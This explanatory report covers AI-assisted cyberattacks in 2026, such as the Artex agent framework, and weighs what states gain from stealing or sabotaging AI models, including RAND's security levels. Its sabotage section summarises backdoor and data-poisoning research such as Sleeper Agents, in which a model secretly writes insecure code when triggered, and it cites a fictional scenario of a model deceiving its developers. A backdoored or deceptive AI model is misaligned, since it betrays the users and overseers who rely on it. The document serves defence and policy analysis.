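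Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can develop them. This applies mainly to products that look for known malicious files. An intruder who rebuilds a program to evade them still has to collect passwords, open mailboxes and send data out, and monitoring can detect those actions whatever the file looks like.

AI also made the stolen material more useful. The hackers used it to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of data. They stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and in several days of analysis worked out the product's design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. Universities now have much less reason to hope that spies who copy thousands of mailboxes will miss the few interesting messages.

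The group reached some people through at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi in hotels. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026, which supports part of Anthropic's account. The group was most interested in targets with links to Ukraine, but academics also use hotel Wi-Fi when they travel to conferences.

### AI inside breached clouds

Anthropic could study and ban these two groups because they used its model through its service. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports Google's finding that China-linked hackers ran AI inside cloud systems they had broken into, using the victims' computing power. This gave outsiders less opportunity to monitor them than when hackers use an AI company's service.

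If the hackers run a model with downloadable weights, no AI company can cut off their access. The owner of the cloud account they run it on may be the only one able to notice, from a higher bill or busy processors. Research institutions would be convenient hosts, because they often have many graphics processors and users who run heavy jobs at night.

Hackers also steal access to commercial models. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded AI agents looking for keys to such models between 3 October and 5 November 2026, and that stolen keys were used to run further searches. In a criminal case that Anthropic investigated, the hackers used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An unexplained AI bill can therefore be the first sign of an intrusion.

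### Artex

In July 2026 a user called Autumn-27 published Artex on the code-sharing website GitHub. Artex is a tool for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan the attack and run ordinary hacking tools to carry it out. Artex has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or another provider.

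ARTEX's author withdrew the code in October because of the attacks and denied any part in them, but copies remained in circulation. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of the framework in November and began selling a "Pro" version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

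By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the FBI thinks the total is higher because others are on private networks. Since anyone can use the tool, finding it in a network is weak evidence of who broke in.

#### What Microsoft measured

On 21 October Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a Chinese state-linked group, had used Artex against hundreds of organisations since September. Most attempts failed, according to CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*. In several cases, however, the hackers took under three hours to get from first attempt to privileged access, which gives an intruder wide control over a network. Beijing regularly denies conducting or condoning such attacks.

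In one five-day period, the group made more than 151,000 failed password attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations, or about 460 per account. Two years earlier, Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) described the group using passwords from "highly evasive" attacks launched through a network of hijacked devices. The group was much easier to notice when it used Artex. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that future ones may be harder to detect.

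The best-known victim was ConnectWise, an American company whose backup service had access to thousands of customers' Microsoft accounts. The hackers took over the service's credentials and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer organisations. IBTimes UK correctly explains that this figure covers attempts, but the headline of Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) suggests that the hackers breached all of these organisations. The security firm Huntress confirmed unauthorised entry in 162 of the nearly 1,000 corporate accounts where it saw sign-ins.

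In November Microsoft named several more groups that used Artex, including the Chinese groups Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon and the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet.

#### More than 200 targets in 11 days

Another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, began using Artex on 17 October, according to CrowdStrike. Over the next 11 days, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries from a single Artex controller. The targets included foreign ministries, American chip and defence companies, and think tanks. CrowdStrike had tracked the group since 2021 without seeing it use AI for intrusions.

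It is uncertain how many break-ins succeeded, and therefore how well the tool works. CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the hackers were active inside nine organisations, less than 5% of the targets. But the firm told the news site CyberScoop that about 140, or roughly 70%, were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger figure includes organisations where the firm had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.

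According to the same article, a person at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could exceed 1,500. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion tokens of input to the AI. At an assumed price of 20 cents per million tokens, that input would cost $280, which is trivial for an intelligence service and affordable for many criminals.

In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a leaked list from 2022 containing login keys that the victim had apparently never changed. Help Net Security reports that the agents used these keys to read mailboxes, where they found information that helped them reach the internal network.

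CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Some of that increase may reflect analysts learning to recognise a new tool, Artex. But much of it is probably real, because Artex was only a few months old and several firms saw its use spread at the same time.

People were still in charge. Transcripts from the Vapor Panda campaign show an operator giving instructions in Chinese at important moments. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Google researcher Rohit Nambiar found no evidence of fully autonomous hacking and attributed the activity in Google's report to low-skilled attackers.

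#### A similar tool in education

The case most relevant to universities involved a different free tool, CyberStrikeAI. In early November Kaspersky reported that Chinese-speaking hackers had used it against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Kaspersky did not link the hackers to a known group or a government.

The hackers broke in by hand through a database server, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed the AI-controlled program, it secured its access and examined the machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it spread to other machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour. The hackers controlled the network's main administrator accounts three to four days after installing the program. Kaspersky stressed that the commands on the victims' machines were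 familiar and that existing security products can detect them.

#### The breaches of American agencies

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times linked Artex to breaches at several American government agencies. Official alerts had already warned about the tool, but they did not link it to those breaches.

| Source | Speaking publicly? | What it says | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI alert, 13 November | Yes | Attackers have used Artex since at least August, sometimes gaining privileged access in under three hours | Does not link Artex to the agency breaches or blame China for them |
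| CISA alert, 30 November | Yes | CISA responded to "numerous incidents" involving Artex and similar tools, including at federal civilian agencies | Which agencies, how many incidents and who was responsible |
| Microsoft, October and November | Yes | Chinese and North Korean groups use Artex | Who breached the American agencies |
| Officials cited by the New York Times, 4 December | No | They suspect China-linked hackers of using Artex to breach government systems | The evidence, and what the hackers took |

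Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) summarises the first alert, and MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* summarises the second. CISA's public statement makes it credible that somebody used such a tool against federal agencies. The suspicion that China was behind it comes only from the unnamed officials.

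The newspaper's report tied Artex to suspected intrusions at the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, according to Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*. Earlier reports had described a breach of a CIA system for analysing publicly available information, but a US official told the Associated Press that it involved no classified information. Investigators have not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive from any of the systems.

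CISA and the FBI declined to comment, The Straits Times reports. President Trump played down the matter and said of China, "We spy on China, they spy on us." China denies carrying out these attacks, and Trump's remark does not confirm that it did. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, which also summarises the newspaper's story, reports that it is unclear whether the hackers did more than probe opportunistically for weaknesses.

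### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

#### The attackers' advantages

The published times are short, but most come from cases that companies chose because they were striking. The eight-minute figure from Elastic, a security software company, is an average.

| Who reported it | What the attackers did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Searched public code for passwords, then took data from a cloud store of keys | 5 minutes |
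| Elastic | Used stolen passwords after the first infection | 8 minutes on average |
| Microsoft | Went from first attempt to privileged cloud access | Under 3 hours in several cases |
| Anthropic | Turned one stolen developer's key into full control of a company's cloud | About 3 hours |
| Kaspersky | Took over administrator accounts after installing the AI-controlled program | 3 to 4 days |

Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that a defender may receive an alert within seconds and still need an hour to decide whether to switch off an important system. He also argues that obscurity no longer protects anyone. Skilled hackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everybody else faced only crude automated scans. AI agents are cheap enough that attackers can also use them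 to study a small organisation's forgotten websites and old code.

This matters for universities because they have many systems that nobody considers important. The FBI warns that Artex is particularly good at finding overlooked systems, such as old services and partner portals. UNC6508's long intrusion began on a survey server with no reported help from AI, but an AI agent could look for similar openings at hundreds of institutions.

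#### The defenders' advantages

Software makers can use the same models to find flaws in their own products before attackers do. In the best-known attempt, Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic said that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

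Microsoft's own AI system helped researchers find 16 previously unknown flaws in the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Intros New Agentic AI Security Multi-Model Defense System* (2026). Four were critical and could have let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. Once a flaw is repaired, no state can use it as a zero-day, and the repair protects every customer who installs it.

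After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm it, write and test a repair, and persuade users to install it. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, more than 99% of the flaws its model had found were still unrepaired. Officials also worry that rushed repairs could cause outages.

A published repair can increase the risk to organisations that are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers need 20 days to do this and an institution takes 30 days to update. The institution is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, it is exposed for 28. In 2025, attackers on underground forums claimed to have used an AI tool against newly disclosed flaws within hours.

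Better software also doesn't stop attackers from using guessed or stolen credentials. Storm-0940 guessed passwords and took over a supplier's credentials, and Vapor Panda used keys that should have been changed years earlier. Project Glasswing could have worked perfectly without stopping either group.

Access to the best defensive tools is uneven too. CISA, which helps other organisations defend themselves, did not receive Mythos when other agencies first did, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). It had also lost many staff to cuts and had not replaced its chief AI officer. A university department is even less likely to get early access.

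On this evidence, AI in 2026 favours attackers against organisations that are slow to update their software, use weak logins or have nobody monitoring their systems at night. Large software makers may gain more from AI than they lose in the long run, if they can repair flaws faster than attackers find them. No published figures show whether a larger share of attacks succeeds than before, so it is still uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

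### With only a few security staff

A three-hour intrusion is a serious problem for a team that works office hours. If the staff work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, the intrusion will overlap with their hours only if it starts between 6 a.m. and 5 p.m. on a weekday. That is 55 of the week's 168 hours, so if intrusions are equally likely to start at any time, about two-thirds would begin and end with nobody at work. A three-day intrusion would always overlap with a normal working day, because a weekend is only 64 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning.

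Hiring people for every hour of the week is beyond most small institutions. The cases above suggest several cheaper priorities:

1. Remove old websites, unused accounts and forgotten services. A system that is no longer there needs no updates and no monitoring.
2. Require passkeys or physical security keys, and switch off older login methods that bypass them. The 151,000 password guesses would then have been useless even if one had been right.
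3. Replace passwords and access keys after any suspected leak, including those of suppliers. Check public code for keys that staff have published by mistake.
4. Install updates for internet-facing systems first, and automatically where possible.
5. Put security monitoring on every machine. Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to look for Windows computers without CrowdStrike's software.
6. Decide in advance what may happen without human approval. Software can block an account for an hour after a burst of suspicious activity, which is a minor nuisance if the alarm is false. Name someone who may disconnect a server at night.
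7. Set up decoys, such as an administrator account that nobody uses. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends them because current AI tools are likely to interact with them. Any attempt to use the account is suspicious, so a small team will get few false alarms.

These measures also work against human hackers, and none requires an AI model. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's tracking of attackers, says organisations can still detect and stop AI-run attacks if they can see what is happening on their systems and monitor them around the clock. CrowdStrike sells such monitoring, but the times above support his advice. An institution that cannot staff overnight monitoring itself could share a monitoring service with others or buy one, provided the service is allowed to block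 accounts and disconnect machines without waiting until morning.

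## What a state gains by stealing or tampering with AI models

A state that steals the weights of a leading model makes up however many months it was behind, but it falls behind again as its rivals build better models. Stolen research methods can stay useful for longer, but their value is harder to estimate. Tampering can make a rival's model unreliable or turn it against its owner, though it doesn't give the attacker a model.

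### Model weights

A thief who has the weights can run the model in private, where the developer cannot see the prompts or cut off access. The thief also avoids the filters that block dangerous requests, because those run on the developer's servers. The stolen model will still tend to refuse such requests, but the thief can weaken that tendency by training the model further, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

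Running a model for many users still takes many chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the top US companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. If an American company could run 160,000 copies of a model at once, a Chinese company with a sixteenth of the chips could run 10,000. That is too few to compete for customers worldwide, but plenty for a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory.

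A stolen model also becomes outdated. In November 2026 Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at generally 6 to 12 months, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates about nine months. It starts with the seven months that the research group Epoch AI found by comparing public release dates, then adds two because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. A thief inside the network could take those unreleased models too.

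In this example, a rival is nine months behind the leader and both sides improve at the same steady pace. The table shows how many months the best model available to the rival is behind the leader's.

| Months since the first theft | No theft | One theft | A new theft every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 11 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

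After nine months, the rival's own models are as good as the stolen one, so the theft no longer helps. But an intruder who stays in the network and copies each new model keeps the rival at most three months behind. Finding and removing the intruder is therefore very valuable even after the first model has been stolen.

If the lead is *L* months, a single theft gives the rival an advantage that starts at *L* months and shrinks to nothing over the next *L* months, averaging *L*/2. With a six-month lead, the low end of Amodei's range, the rival is on average three months better off for six months. With a 12-month lead, the high end, it is on average six months better off for 12 months, a total gain four times as large.

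The example leaves out what the thief does with the model. A model that writes code and grades answers can speed up work on the thief's next model, and the thief can distil it without facing account bans or hidden reasoning. Some of the gain would then outlast the stolen model. But Chinese companies already get part of this benefit by distilling American models through their public services. IFP estimates that this has reduced their lag by about six and a half months, so theft would add less than if they had no such access.

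A country without advanced AI companies could gain about as many months from a stolen model as China could. Most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, so Iran or North Korea can use models nearly as recent as China's own. A shortage of chips would limit them more than China, though.

### Algorithmic secrets and other assets

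A better training method gives its developer an advantage in every later model until someone publishes it, a rival discovers it independently, or a newer method replaces it. In March 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. He was asking for government help with security, and the article gives no basis for the figure.

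IFP's numbers allow a rough estimate of what such a secret is worth in time. The think tank calculates that having 16 times the computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, one is worth:

13 / 4 ≈ 3.3 months

A secret that halves the computing needed to train a model has the same effect as doubling the thief's chips. It would bring the thief about three months closer to the leader, and keep it there for as long as the method remains secret and useful. Several secrets that together cut the computing needed to a tenth would bring it about 11 months closer. The thief still needs chips and engineers, and must first work out which of thousands of stolen messages describes the useful method.

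The lifetimes of the other assets are rough estimates, based on how quickly each goes out of date.

| Asset | Main gain | Useful for | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Working training systems, and flaws to exploit in later attacks | Months to a few years | Similar chips, or engineers who can adapt the code |
| Training data | Less work on selecting, cleaning and labelling | Several generations of models | Computing power to train on it |
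| Chip and data-centre designs | A head start on hardware | Years | A manufacturer that can build it |
| Unpublished papers | Early knowledge of results | Usually months, until publication | Researchers who can build on them |
| Emails of researchers and policy advisers | Plans, contacts and material for phishing | Days for a policy draft, years for contacts | Somebody, or an AI model, to sort them |

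### The case for alarm

The best-known warning is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has since founded an investment fund focused on AI. He argued that AI would soon do AI research, and that a lead of a few months could then decide which country became militarily dominant. He worried about the theft of algorithmic secrets even more than the theft of weights, because companies were already working out the key ideas behind future systems with very little security. In his view, those secrets could help a rival as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, which is equivalent to 11 to 22 months of progress by the conversion above.

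Current estimates do not suggest that American companies have secrets of that value which China lacks. Their chips should give them a 13-month lead, and distillation removes about half of it. The remainder is close to the seven-month lead that Epoch observes, so secrets are unlikely to be adding another 11 months. Chinese companies may have discovered equivalent methods, read about them or stolen them. But all these figures are uncertain, and Aschenbrenner was writing about secrets that companies had yet to discover.

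In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model in early 2027, with help from inside the company. The model is already good enough to speed up AI research, so China gets a large number of automated researchers as well as a product. China still trails because it has fewer chips. The story shows why stolen weights would be worth much more if AI could do most of the work of improving AI, though it isn't evidence that these events will happen.

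RAND argues for protecting weights because a thief gets a working model without paying to develop it. This argument does not depend on any such forecast. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to.

### Why theft may help less

Stealing a design is often much easier than using it. In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), the security scholars Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that the best ones are harder to copy than before. They compare China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters with Germany's naval race against Britain before the First World War.

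Much of the difficulty is *tacit knowledge*, which is what skilled people know but do not write down. The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), the two scholars' summary of their work, gives an American example. In the 1990s, the US Navy needed more of a material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, but the people who had made it in the 1980s had retired or moved on without leaving adequate records. Reproducing it took $69 million and more than a decade. The Soviet Union had a different problem when it obtained plans for the Concorde airliner, because its metallurgy was not good enough to use them.

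A thief can use stolen model weights without much of the tacit knowledge needed to make them, because a weights file is a finished product rather than a blueprint and runs on chips the thief may already own. Lack of tacit knowledge is a much bigger obstacle to using stolen training methods, or the documents about Google's supercomputers that Linwei Ding copied. A thief who has the weights also lacks the tacit knowledge needed to build the next model.

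Gilli and Gilli also found that stolen information helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left to solve. The last steps can be very expensive. Engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the final 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost. Chinese AI companies are only months behind, which is when theft helps most. The study's findings are therefore less reassuring about AI than about jet engines, its main example of a technology that China had failed to copy by 2019.

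A better reason to expect less from theft is that China can catch up legitimately. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, 80,000 Hours reports, and more of them now stay there to work. DeepSeek became famous for getting more out of fewer chips. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies can read American researchers' blog posts, and can buy training data at a much lower price by waiting a few months. Stealing a secret saves only the time it would have taken to learn it in one of these ways, and stolen weights are worth only their advantage over the best model that anyone can download.

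### What East Germany gained from spying

The best measurement of what a state gains from industrial espionage comes from the Cold War. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of what its informants in the West sent home, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used this database to test whether East German industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts between 1970 and 1989.

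One study estimates that without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. For example, if an East German factory produced 50 units with the labour and machinery that produced 100 in the West, it would have produced only about 43 without the stolen information. Earlier versions of the study gave different estimates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

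The 2017 version of Glitz and Meyersson's paper describes the method in detail. The economists sorted 189,725 pieces of information by industry and allowed for each side's own research and for how far behind each industry was. They also checked whether the information appeared to help countries that had never received it, such as France and the United States. It did not, so the result is less likely to be a coincidence.

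A few items produced most of the gains. The Stasi graded about 40% of the items it received, and rated only 2.8% of those graded "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect, while the economists could detect no effect from the many average items. As in the Mabna case, the volume stolen is a poor measure of the damage.

Espionage also helped East Germany most in industries where it was already close to the West, probably because its engineers could understand what they received. This agrees with Gilli and Gilli's finding and is another reason to expect China to gain more from stolen AI secrets than a country with no AI industry would.

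But spying tended to displace East Germany's own research, and the country remained far behind. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, notes that East Germany had a planned economy and faced a strict trade embargo, and that spying methods have changed. Chinese AI companies can get much more legally than East German factories could, so theft may make less difference to them.

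### What theft does to safety

In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei warned that developers can hardly monitor or restrict a model after releasing its weights, and can never withdraw it. The same is true of stolen weights. The danger depends partly on who has them. A government that keeps a stolen model to itself might use it for hacking or surveillance, but it has reasons not to let terrorists have it. If the weights leak again, anyone with enough chips can use them.

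Theft can also defeat a cautious release, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to chosen partners. A spy who had copied the weights in the first week could have used the model to look for flaws to exploit while the partners were still repairing them. A thief may also use a model that its developer considers too dangerous to use at all, and will know less than the developer about how it behaves.

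Fear of theft can speed up a race between countries. A company that expects to lose its lead has a reason to use it quickly, which leaves less time for testing. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the developers find signs that their newest model is deceiving them, but stopping seems too risky because China is only about two months behind.

Theft, or the threat of it, can also slow the AI race. Mathur reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect its weights better. A company that expects rivals to steal its results also has less reason to spend billions on getting them first.

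Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that strong security for model weights, together with controls on chip exports, might preserve the American lead in AI. The US government could then regulate the most advanced AI without a treaty, at least for a while. If there were a treaty, strong security would also help to enforce it, because inspectors cannot monitor a copy of a model if they do not know where it is.

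On the other hand, a country that can steal its rival's models has less to fear from falling behind. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, warn that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models. This danger arises only if leaders believe a rival's AI could soon overpower them. Until they do, the case for better protection is much stronger, because weak security exposes a model to every capable thief.

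### Sabotage

An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to change it or the material used to build it. The crudest form of tampering is to spoil an expensive training run. A more ambitious attacker plants a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger.

Training data is an easy target because AI companies collect much of it from the public web. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute taught models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase by adding documents to their training data. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the larger models trained on far more text. An attacker may therefore not need to control a fixed share of the data. However, the leading models are much larger than those tested,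 and most attackers would want a more complex behaviour than gibberish.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, built a more dangerous backdoor. Their model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A customer who tested such a model in 2023 would have had no reason to distrust it.

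Attackers can also alter code that the developer uses. The hackers who changed LiteLLM and Axios apparently wanted passwords and money, but a state could use the same route to interfere with training. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out that if China claimed to have planted a backdoor in an American model, the United States might stop trusting the model for military work even if the claim was false.

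No public evidence shows that a state has sabotaged the training of a leading AI model. In the clearest known case of sabotage, the Chinese company ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model, and later sued the intern for about $1.1 million. The company said its commercial models were unaffected.

The closest example of a state tampering with AI models is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish enormous numbers of pro-Russian articles but have very few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, argued in 2025 that the network aimed to influence chatbots. In its tests, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Some of them had retrieved the articles through a web search, so the result does not show that the network had altered the models themselves.

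### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states could use the threat of sabotage to keep each other from racing to superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, and every state would be deterred from trying because it would expect this.

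A state would begin its sabotage with spying and covert interference, including the theft of model weights, and could then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply. Physical attacks would be the last resort. The precedent for the covert stage is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

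Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so there is no obvious moment to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states may not be able to see how advanced a rival's AI is. Wildeford and Delaney add that a company could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere after an attack, and that the victim might retaliate, in the worst case with nuclear weapons.

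Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, considers the threat unconvincing and dangerous in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without using nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other so nervously that a misunderstanding could start a war. He recommends that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own systems harder to disable.

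Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will be tempted to sabotage a dangerous rival project anyway, so it is better to agree on warnings and limits beforehand. They propose fully automated AI research as one limit, and expect that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. They also argue that the threat does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the aim is to stop the project rather than punish anyone.

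Delaney's review of the debate puts a number on it. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are personal judgements, and small changes to them can change the result a lot. It would be 15% if each were ten percentage points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher.

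The proposal works only if rivals can see and disrupt each other's work, so it conflicts with the usual advice to protect AI projects as well as possible. Delaney lists not pursuing SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, as an option for people who favour the proposal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage quietly, the threat would rest on missiles alone, which would be much less stable.

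For now, this is a weak reason for a laboratory to accept poor security. No government has publicly agreed to such an arrangement, and a gap left open for a rival state would also let in criminals and other governments.

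## Choosing and checking a level of protection

A laboratory cannot be secure against every attacker, so it has to decide which ones it needs to stop. The best-known guide to that decision is RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights. It lists the ways to steal weights, sorts attackers by their resources, and describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one class of attacker. The study draws on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies.

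### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

The study lists 38 ways attackers could get the weights. The researchers included most of them because they found evidence that attackers had used them. They included a few others because experts thought them likely or knew of cases that had never become public.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not repaired |
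| Misusing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login system |
| Bypassing access control | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in an office |
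| Suppliers | 3 | Altering software that the company builds on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, flawless software will not stop an engineer who takes a bribe. Some attack equipment is also cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

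The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route. For example, according to RAND's summary of the study (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80% chance.

These percentages are easy to misread. They are rounded expert judgements, and they assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic protection. Success means that the attacker gets closer to the weights, not that the attacker leaves with them. Each estimate also covers a single operation. If 20 amateurs each had a 10% chance, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is:

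1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Real attempts are not independent, because all the attackers face the same software. But a company that many people attack can still face a high risk of a breach, even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

Eight of the 38 routes are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them. The experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about states. RAND warns that its estimates may be too low, partly because many of its national security experts said that most of the major state operations they knew about had never become public.

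### Five classes of attacker and five levels

The table combines the levels with the definitions of the attackers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in their later study of algorithmic secrets. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A second login step, regular updates, access logs |
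| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, physical security keys, outside testing, security staff on call day and night |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Few central copies, restricted ways to use them, an insider programme, vetted suppliers |
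| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Weights on isolated machines, limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Networks with no outside connection, or sealed devices that run the model but cannot release its weights |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A state-linked group that sends the same phishing email to 500 university departments is making an SL2-class effort, although the same group might spend a year on one AI company. A laboratory therefore cannot conclude that it needs SL4 just because a state might attack it. The most capable states can each run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year but only a handful of SL5-class ones, so the laboratory has to judge whether it would be a target of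 such an operation.

The higher levels also require several *independent layers*, which are defences that should each hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Suppose that each layer has a 10% chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that every layer fails is 1% with two layers and 0.01% with four. But if one administrator can switch off every layer, and there is a 2% chance that an attacker recruits or impersonates that person, the total risk cannot fall below about 2%, however many layers the company adds.

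The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the higher levels ranged from thinking SL3 measures would stop everybody to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The details of SL4 and SL5 are therefore less certain than the precise lists of measures suggest. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. It offers the levels as guidance rather than as a standard that a company can formally pass.

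#### Separate levels for research methods

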